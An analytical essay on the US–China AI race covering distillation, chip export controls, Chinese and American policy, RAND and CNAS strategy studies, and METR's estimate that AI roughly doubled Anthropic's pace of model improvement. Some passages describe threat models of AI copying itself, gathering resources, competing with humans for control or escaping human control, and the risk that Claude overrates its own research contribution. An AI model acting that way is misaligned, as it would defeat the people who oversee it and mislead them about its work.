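Chinese companies also learn from American ones in ways other than distillation. They read published research, hire people who know how other companies work, and buy training data for less a few months after American companies have bought it. They also learn from a breakthrough what is worth trying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following American companies is worth somewhat more to China than 6.5 months.

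That guess is hard to fit with its own allowance for unreleased models. If the real lead is nine months and following saves China at least 6.5 months, China would be more than 15 months behind without following, which is more than computing power alone explains. Either American companies have other advantages, perhaps in talent or methods, or at least one of the estimates is wrong.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made it harder to collect their models' reasoning. Anthropic thinks this has cut the data that distillers obtain by 90% to 99%. If IFP is right, the gap should now widen by several months, and Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that it could reach nine months. This is a partial test at best, because Washington tightened its rules on renting chips abroad at about the same time. Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access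 to those chips. A wider gap could therefore come from either change.

Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around its defences. Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't hide the code it writes or the tools it uses, and Chinese companies can run the code to check that it works before they train on it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) also points out that only one company may need to succeed, because others can then distil its model.

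Anthropic claims that stopping distillation and evasion of the export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It would benefit commercially from both measures. The lower figure is close to IFP's 13 months, but by the same formula a 24-month lead would require about 170 times China's computing power.

### What Beijing is trying to build

These measurements don't show what China wants to do with its AI. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2025 that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. This is good evidence of rivalry, but China could gain that influence by selling cheap models and setting technical standards, without trying to build superintelligence.

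Beijing's published plans focus mostly on using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan, which calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan sets no target for AGI or superintelligence. Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found officials encouraging distillation because it makes AI cheap enough to use throughout manufacturing (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs*).

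According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. But they couldn't legally buy the best chips, so the figure doesn't show how much they wanted to spend. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the industry's direction both to its constraints and to Beijing's policies. If a chip shortage explains much of China's interest in cheap and practical AI, a larger supply could change its priorities.

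One decision suggests that the Chinese government isn't treating superintelligence as an emergency. When the US approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, in January 2026, the Chinese government told companies to hold off on buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers. If the government expected the first superintelligence to decide the balance of power within a few years, it would probably have let them buy the chips. The companies wanted chips badly enough to buy gaming cards instead, which suggests that they are in more of a hurry than the government.

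Some leaders of Chinese AI companies are openly ambitious. ChatGPT convinced Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, that AGI was worth pursuing, and in 2024 he warned that China would "forever be a follower" if it kept imitating others. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* also describes a meeting at which Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly argued that copying Claude could help ByteDance narrow the gap but would make it hard for the company to pull ahead. ByteDance may also have wanted to avoid trouble with Washington.

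Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) concludes from such statements that Chinese companies are starting to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. However, a company that automates its own research could get well past AGI without having planned to.

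### The warning in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the warning the strongest language on this danger in such an authoritative outlet. Party members generally treat *Qiushi* articles as political guidance, according to Table.Media's *National security* (2026).

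NDTV's *Explained* traces the idea to a September 2024 safety framework, in which Chinese regulators accepted that a future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control". *Qiushi* gave this concern more political weight, but some readers may take the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

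The article doesn't call for slower development. In February, the Party's main newspaper had printed a plainer appeal for restraint by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who warned against an arms race and preferred to slow down slightly and make AI safe (*People's Daily*, 2026), though that was one scientist's view. When American executives proposed slowing down in September, the state newspaper *China Daily* called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

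In an essay that month, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, worried most about foreign enemies using AI to spread rumours and undermine the Party. Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that he didn't mention human extinction. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that he also feared leading countries would use their advantage to control technology and monopolise standards. A government with those fears has a reason to keep up with the United States even if it also worries about losing control of AI.

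The *Qiushi* article can support either side of the argument about racing. Leaders who believe an intelligence explosion could kill everyone have a strong reason to prevent one. But Aschenbrenner expected China to start racing once its leaders understood how powerful superintelligence would be, and the article suggests that some of them are beginning to take superintelligence seriously.

### If Chinese aims changed, or were secret

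China could change course quickly because its companies already have the researchers and the models. If Beijing merged four companies with equal numbers of chips, the new company would have four times the computing power of each original one, which is worth about 6.5 months by IFP's estimate. The United States could respond with a merger of its own, and neither government has done this yet. Still, a lead of six or seven months depends partly on Chinese companies continuing to compete with one another.

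Published plans are also poor evidence of whether China has a secret programme. The American government told the public nothing about the Manhattan Project until it had used the bomb. However, a secret project to build superintelligence would need a great many chips, and China is short of them. Many of the chips it uses are in foreign data centres, whose owners can see who is renting them. Diverting enough chips to such a project would probably leave noticeably fewer for China's commercial developers.

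A secret project may become easier to hide as China makes more of its own chips. DeepSeek is already moving its software to Huawei's chips. Tighter American controls would slow Chinese companies for now, but would push more of the work into data centres inside China, where outsiders would find it harder to see who is using the chips.

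## How winning the race became United States policy

American officials described AI as a race with China well before anyone measured the gap in months. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was underprepared. It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers, and tighter controls on chip exports. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that many of the commissioners were insiders in an industry that stood to gain from such spending.

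President Trump made winning the AI race official policy in July 2025. Since then, he and his officials have used "winning" sometimes to mean selling American technology to most of the world, and sometimes to mean staying ahead of China in the most capable models. A country could do either without being the first to build superintelligence.

### The Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It opens with a statement from Trump that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The government's *AI Action Plan* web page gives a reason: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and gain economic and security benefits. This reason concerns the size of the ecosystem, and a country could have the most customers, data centres and developers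 even if a rival had trained the best model a few months earlier.

The policies fit that reading. *America's AI Action Plan* groups 30 of them under innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, and none of their headings mentions AGI or superintelligence. One policy is to encourage open-weight AI, which makes sense if the aim is for developers everywhere to build on American models. It would be strange if the first owner of superintelligence could dominate everyone else, because China can download an open model as easily as an ally can. A few headings are closer to Aschenbrenner's concerns, including those on high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and on research into how to control AI.

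In his speech that day, Trump said America would win "[b]ecause we will not allow any foreign nation to beat us", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. He said the greatest threat was "to forfeit the race and force our partners into rival technology", according to remarks reproduced by the government broadcaster VOA. He wanted the whole world to run "on the backbone of American technology".

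The plan compares this contest to the space race, which had a clear finish in July 1969, whereas a contest for market share has no set end. The Moon landing gave the United States prestige but not power over the Soviet Union, which overtook it in intercontinental missiles at about the same time.

Such a broad goal was easy to support. The next day, the White House collected endorsements in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). The National Mining Association welcomed the plan's recognition of coal power, and the soft-drink makers' trade body welcomed its help for manufacturing. Meta's head of global affairs said Trump's leadership would "help us keep our foot on the gas". Anthropic was also encouraged, but asked for strong export controls and attention to catastrophic risks.

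### Mark Beall's two races

A month before the plan came out, Mark Beall, who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, told the House committee on competition with China that the United States was in two races. One was for commercial, economic and military advantage, and he thought America could and should win it. The other was towards superintelligence, and he said it "cannot be won – only survived".

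Beall thought that superintelligence without guardrails could destroy electrical grids or develop incurable viruses, whichever country built it. He wanted the government to stop China from buying or stealing American technology, and to deploy American AI faster at home and among allies. He also thought the government should be open to a narrow dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence, and that the two countries might reach a deal to prevent superintelligence if both could verify compliance.

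Beall's advice accepts much of the case for competing with China but rejects its conclusion about superintelligence. But the same companies are running in both races, using the same chips, and a firm that automates its own research to get ahead commercially is also on the most direct route to superintelligence. His position therefore needs a line between the two races that inspectors could check, and critics of deterrence by sabotage had already shown how hard it is to draw one. The Action Plan took up his advice on protecting and promoting American AI. On diplomacy with China, its headings mention only countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

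### Selling chips to the rival

The plan also promised to enforce export controls on computing power and close loopholes in the controls on chipmaking. In practice, the administration has moved in both directions. The main changes were these:

| Date | What Washington did | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China under earlier limits | Tighter |
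| July 2025 | Agreed to let H20 sales resume | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extended restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Tighter |
| October 2025 | Agreed to suspend that extension for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Approved sales of the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Required licences for advanced chips going to five other countries | Tighter |

The reversal in October 2025 was part of a trade truce. China had answered the September rule with sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and both governments then shelved their measures. Trump said afterwards that Nvidia would talk to China about chip exports, though not about its most advanced chips, as Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι* reported. The United States was now bargaining over chip controls. A government convinced that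 computing power would decide who ruled the world would be reluctant to do so, although it might have little choice if its factories needed rare earths.

The Commerce Department issued the latest rule on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* explains that the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. This makes it harder to repeat what four Chinese engineers did in 2025, when they took suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia. Chinese companies could still look for data centres in countries that aren't on the list.

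That week Trump also told Fox News that he might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, after newer chips had overtaken them. By a rough estimate, limiting the age of the chips China can buy would protect the American lead much less than limiting their number. The computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years, so a chip two or three years old gives roughly half as much per dollar as a new one. Suppose Chinese companies could buy older chips without limit and spent a quarter as much as American companies, about the same share as in 2025. The leading American companies would eventually have about eight times their computing power, compared with 16 times now. By the Institute for Progress's formula, that would cut the American lead, before any help from distillation, from 13 months to just under 10. If Chinese companies matched American spending,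 the lead would fall to about three months.

There is a reasonable case for selling chips to China, because developers who depend on Nvidia have less reason to buy from Huawei and Washington keeps the power to cut them off. Beijing seemed to recognize the danger of this dependence in January 2026, when it told companies to hold off on the H200. The argument works well if winning means having the world run on American technology. It is much harder to reconcile with the claim that the first superintelligence will settle everything by about 2030, because a rival's dependence on American chips in 2035 would then be worth very little. The race Aschenbrenner describes would be nearly over by late 2028 or 2029, when Trump would consider selling Blackwell chips.

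Officials disagree, which is part of why the policy doesn't follow from one settled view of the race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department was delaying restrictions on certain Nvidia chips, and Trump put off tougher limits before the summit. "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there," he told reporters.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

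On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The agreement is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. At the meeting, Trump said, "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead", according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Winning here meant staying ahead, which an outside auditor can't judge. No company promised to give up the lead for safety.

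Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to the announcement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Trump's September order had made "Super Intelligence" a synonym for AI in general, so the wording doesn't commit anyone to reaching superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

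*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson would help lead the task force. The Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor as its three vice chairs. The members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Bessent. Investor David Sacks, Trump's first AI czar, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

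The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, though it may get more time. It must also review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and recommend better responses using powers that agencies already have. Its charter warns against overregulation, and officials told the Journal that risk would still be managed mainly through industry.

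Clayton gave the clearest official reason for wanting to be first. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Journal. He added that "being first will better enable us to address those risks", meaning particularly risks from adversaries. This resembles Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead allows time for safety. But Aschenbrenner wanted that time so the United States could pause for perhaps six months if necessary, and on 30 September Clayton had rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. A country that won't pause can still use a lead in other ways. If its companies are first to build a model that finds security flaws, for example, they can repair important software before a rival has a similar model. But this would not reduce the danger that the leader loses control of its own AI.

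Clayton compared his approach to early aviation, where he said the country had "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". The history supports him less than he implied. The Wright brothers flew first, in 1903, but by the First World War European aircraft were so much better that American squadrons in France flew mostly French ones. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 brought in federal safety rules, which required pilots to get licences and aircraft to pass inspection. Those rules were compulsory, unlike the Accord, and they helped the industry by making passengers less afraid to fly.

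### Two accounts of the talks with Beijing

While his officials spoke of staying first, Trump was also opening talks with China. At a summit in Washington in late September, he and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The official American account, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to the passages of it in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

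InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel, what each side would have to tell the other, or when the channel would open. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, it is unclear whether Washington would have to warn Beijing. The United States and the Soviet Union were far more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

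Despite the talks, Trump told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", in remarks reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", well above the seven months that Epoch AI measures between released models. He also didn't want to share technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

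Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The White House had not released an official account when CNA published its analysis of the meeting, so the American version comes from television interviews with Trump and Bessent. The Chinese version comes from state media, including Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
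|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Trump: he and Xi both want moderate regulation and will work on it together | More communication and coordination against AI's safety risks |
| Human control | Bessent: people must be involved in military decisions, and AI must not take major military action by itself | AI must always remain under human control |
| Advanced chips | Bessent: the United States will restrict sales | Absent from the official account of the meeting, though two ministries objected to the new rule |

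The military agreement would be the most important item if both sides confirmed it. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement. Bessent's version, which he gave in a CNBC interview reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), covers far more kinds of weapon. But the Chinese wording doesn't mention the armed forces, and a general statement about human control commits neither side to much.

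BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but lists none, and the phrase does not appear in Global Times' account or in Bessent's. BigGo Finance also reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence but did not go into a definition. Since Trump uses the word for all AI, they may not have discussed superintelligence at all.

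On the day of the meeting, Trump also told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That is compatible with a deal between two countries and suggests what kind of deal he might accept. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, doubted that one was close. She told CNA that a scandal over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China had probably made safety talks less likely, and that Beijing could see the infighting in Washington and didn't know whom to talk to.

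### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Trump's orders, the Accord and the Force remained in place, because none of them needed a vote. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the result had not changed Trump's basic approach to China either.

The elections did make Trump's promises to Beijing less reliable. Guo thought he had less room to keep them, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected a more "tit-for-tat" relationship once the new Congress met in January 2027. The MATCH Act, a bill from April 2026 that would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, could be one cause. Another analyst who spoke to CNA thought Beijing would treat it as a serious provocation. Trump could veto such a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

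A Democratic Congress seems unlikely to abandon the race with China. Biden's administration introduced the first broad export controls on advanced chips in October 2022, and many members of both parties want them tighter. The change in Congress may bring stricter controls and closer scrutiny of AI companies. It may also make it harder for Trump to give up either in exchange for a safety agreement.

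### RAND's case for keeping options open

In 2026 RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*. Its proposal, called Freedom of Action, starts from the view that nobody knows enough yet to commit to one strategy. Clark (2026) summarises the study in *Import AI 473*. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the policy he describes.

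The RAND researchers set out seven strategies the United States could follow. They also list what would have to be true for different approaches to make sense:

| Strategy | What the United States would do | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead development and suppress other countries' programmes | One country can gain a decisive advantage, and America can keep it |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with other countries, including China, and pool computing power | Countries can cooperate, and people can live safely alongside advanced AI |
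| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, phased release, independent tests and incident reports | People can live safely alongside advanced AI |
| Moratorium | Seek a worldwide halt above set thresholds, with verification | Countries can agree to restrain themselves |
| Deterrence | Stop its own frontier development and prevent or destroy foreign programmes | Governments can suppress rival programmes |
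| Continuity of Society | Build scattered settlements that can survive AI attacks | Everything else has failed |
| Acceleration | Let markets and rapid improvement produce safety as a by-product | Holding AI back is more dangerous than developing it |

Dominance is the only strategy whose central aim is to be first. Under a moratorium or Deterrence, the United States would stop its own frontier work, and under Co-development there would be no single winner. If the danger is near, the RAND researchers favour strategies that buy time and build defences. If it is far off, or if people would be in more danger without advanced AI, the case for speed is stronger.

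Dominance works only if several uncertain premises are all true, so a president could think each one more likely than not and still think the strategy will probably fail. Suppose the president sees a 60% chance that people can live safely with superintelligence, a 60% chance that its first owner gains a decisive advantage, and a 60% chance that America can then suppress its rivals. If the three are independent, the chance that all hold is about 22%. They probably aren't independent, since an AI that gives a decisive advantage should also make suppression easier, so the real figure could be higher.

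Freedom of Action instead calls for spending money now on things that are useful under several strategies. The government would pay for safety research and for tools that keep people in control. It would develop ways to monitor its rivals' computing power and to verify an agreement. It would also overhaul the security agencies for AI, prepare citizens and companies for disruption, and have emergency plans ready. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) had proposed something similar, with six possible strategies and a set of "no-regret steps".

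Clark thinks current policy is mostly Acceleration, and compares it to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on brakes. This is a little unfair to the Action Plan, which includes research on controlling AI, a system for evaluating it and plans for responding to incidents. But listing these measures in a plan takes little commitment, and the Force's preference for leaving risk to industry supports his reading.

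RAND's proposal has a weakness. Some options expire and others conflict, so a government that tries to keep every option open still has to decide early which ones it is willing to lose. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a moratorium may no longer work after a government has encouraged such models for several years. Preparing to suppress foreign programmes could also convince China that an offer of joint development was a trick.

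Other RAND work is more wary of racing. Frelinger and Mueller consider an all-out race itself a serious risk to American security. Their plan for a more resilient AI industry would make a rival's success less frightening. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the contest as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, and criticises security officials who see it as a sprint that will be over in a few years. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) looks for steps that different sides could accept, including a global security architecture stable enough for people to build AI without losing control of their own affairs.

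### CNAS on turning AGI into power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* came out in August 2026, a few weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. It offers a framework for explaining how either power might gain or lose influence as AGI develops, a question the official statements hardly address.

Under this approach, unlike in most talk of a race, the winner can lose influence. For example, an American company could build AGI first and sell it only to customers Washington approved. If allies feared depending on a system that an American president could switch off, they might choose a weaker Chinese model that they could download and run themselves. America would then lose the customers whom Trump wanted on American technology, despite having trained AGI first. Or the first AGI could put so many people out of work that the government spent the next few years dealing with unrest at home, while China watched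 and adopted the technology more carefully.

The two countries may not be competing for the same thing, either. *Sharper* (2026), a CNAS digest that featured the study, described Washington and Beijing as following "dramatically different strategies" for global leadership. If China puts AI into its factories faster while America builds better models, each government could reasonably claim to be ahead.

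A country that builds AGI first is most likely to lose influence in these ways if it still needs factories, soldiers and allies to make use of it. The danger is smaller if AGI leads to superintelligence within months, because that country might then need very little from anyone else. Aschenbrenner could therefore still be right, but his conclusion depends on takeoff being fast as well as early.

In RAND's study, pursuing dominance makes sense only if several assumptions prove true, so the study doesn't support being first as a goal in itself. CNAS's framework allows for losses of influence as well as gains, so it gives no reason to assume that the first country to build AGI will end up better off. The Force could test these assumptions before it reports in February 2027. Its tasks, as the Journal describes them, cover AI's risks, existing laws and the government's ability to respond, but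 not whether being first would give the United States the advantage Clayton expects.

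## The evidence of November 2026 and the forecasts for 2027

The value of reaching superintelligence first depends largely on whether AI speeds up its own development. Outsiders had little direct evidence about this until the second half of 2026. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research its Claude models were doing. In November, METR, whose staff had spent eleven weeks inside the company, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The AI Futures Project then moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

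### Anthropic's index and the doubts about a feedback loop

Anthropic's index sorts the company's research and development work by how far Claude has automated it. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, under human supervision, as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so if Claude overrates its own contribution, the figures will be too high.

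Anthropic had earlier relied on staff surveys, which are hard to interpret. In May METR (2026) criticised the company for using one in a risk report, citing the small sample, the way the questions were framed and the limited choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argued that if the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher achieved. One common economic formula multiplies a researcher's output by 8 raised to the power of coding's share of the job, which gives a factor of 2 if coding was a third of the job and 2.8 if it was half. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions. Even if he is right, a company whose researchers each achieve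 twice as much may not progress twice as fast, because they still share the same chips.

Faster research also need not keep accelerating. In July Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper, which METR's *Notes* summarises, that models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. In February Kwa had published a simple model in which 99% of AI research is automated by about 2032.

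Ramez Naam based his doubts on results from inside the AI companies. In September he interpreted OpenAI's record on real research tasks as showing no improvement. He later added data from Google, and he argues that work at both companies is much messier than any benchmark and that AI can do only much shorter pieces of it by itself. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not released enough detail.

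### What METR found at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

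METR published its findings on 5 November. Its central judgement, quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader who redrew METR's graph puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15. If these estimates are right, Anthropic's models improved about as much in one year as they would have in two at the old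 rate.

| What METR estimated | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within METR's chosen analysis. Other analyses gave figures as low as 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration.

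According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its scores a better guide to real progress.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and made few contributions entirely by itself. METR saw some signs that this would soon change.

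The staff's own estimates of the benefit were much higher. In informal polls on Slack, people using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

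### What the public could not see

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR itself considers ideal.

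There are some reasons to trust it. METR is funded by donations and could publish its main conclusions freely. Its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But METR could study only what Anthropic gave it, and in a few cases the company withheld information it considered too sensitive. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and signs of fast progress would probably attract investors.

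ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up could show other companies how to achieve it. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against the limits in its safety policy.

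METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was a speed-up factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

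METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who built the 2020 compute model and now works at METR, went further after reading the November assessment. To her, it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

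### How the AI Futures Project turned this into dates

Lifland and his colleagues wanted to know how much AI alone was speeding up progress, because their model predicts that quantity. They estimated that METR's findings implied a factor of 1.7. Simple arithmetic gives the same result. At 1.9 times the old pace, the extra progress is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7. Other figures that METR considered plausible would give different answers:

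| Overall acceleration | Pace if AI caused half of the extra progress | Pace if AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

The first two rows are close to what Greenblatt had expected for the year, so a forecaster who trusted the figure for all developers more than the figure for Anthropic would have little reason to change a forecast like his.

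A factor of 1.7 is still a large effect. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up progress this much requires making employees much more than 1.7 times as productive. Suppose half of a company's progress comes from having more chips, and AI doesn't yet speed up that half. The other half must then go 2.4 times as fast to bring the total to 1.7. If the speed of that half grows only with the square root of research labour, because researchers compete for the same chips, the staff must be nearly six times as productive.

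The forecasters had not expected anything like this. In August even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The group calculated that this put reality five months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*. They then estimated the arrival of an SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for an SAR | Main assumption |
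|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, fitted to the 1.7 figure | February 2027 | Automation keeps speeding up research |
| Growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues without speeding up |
| Growth in AI's usefulness per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 | Each new point adds more than the last |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | The recent trend continues |
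| Toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion |
| Staff's reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 | Productivity keeps growing exponentially |

The group got the February date by running its existing model many times with different assumptions and keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. This is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model is basically right. But few of the original runs had reached that figure, so the date depends on combinations of assumptions that the forecasters had considered unlikely three months earlier. They also looked for mistakes in the model that could explain the surprise, and reached no firm conclusion. If the model left out something important, the runs that matched November's figure could still be wrong about 2027.

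The six methods give less support than six independent methods would, because the first relies directly on METR's estimate and at least two others rely on what Anthropic or its staff reported about their own work.

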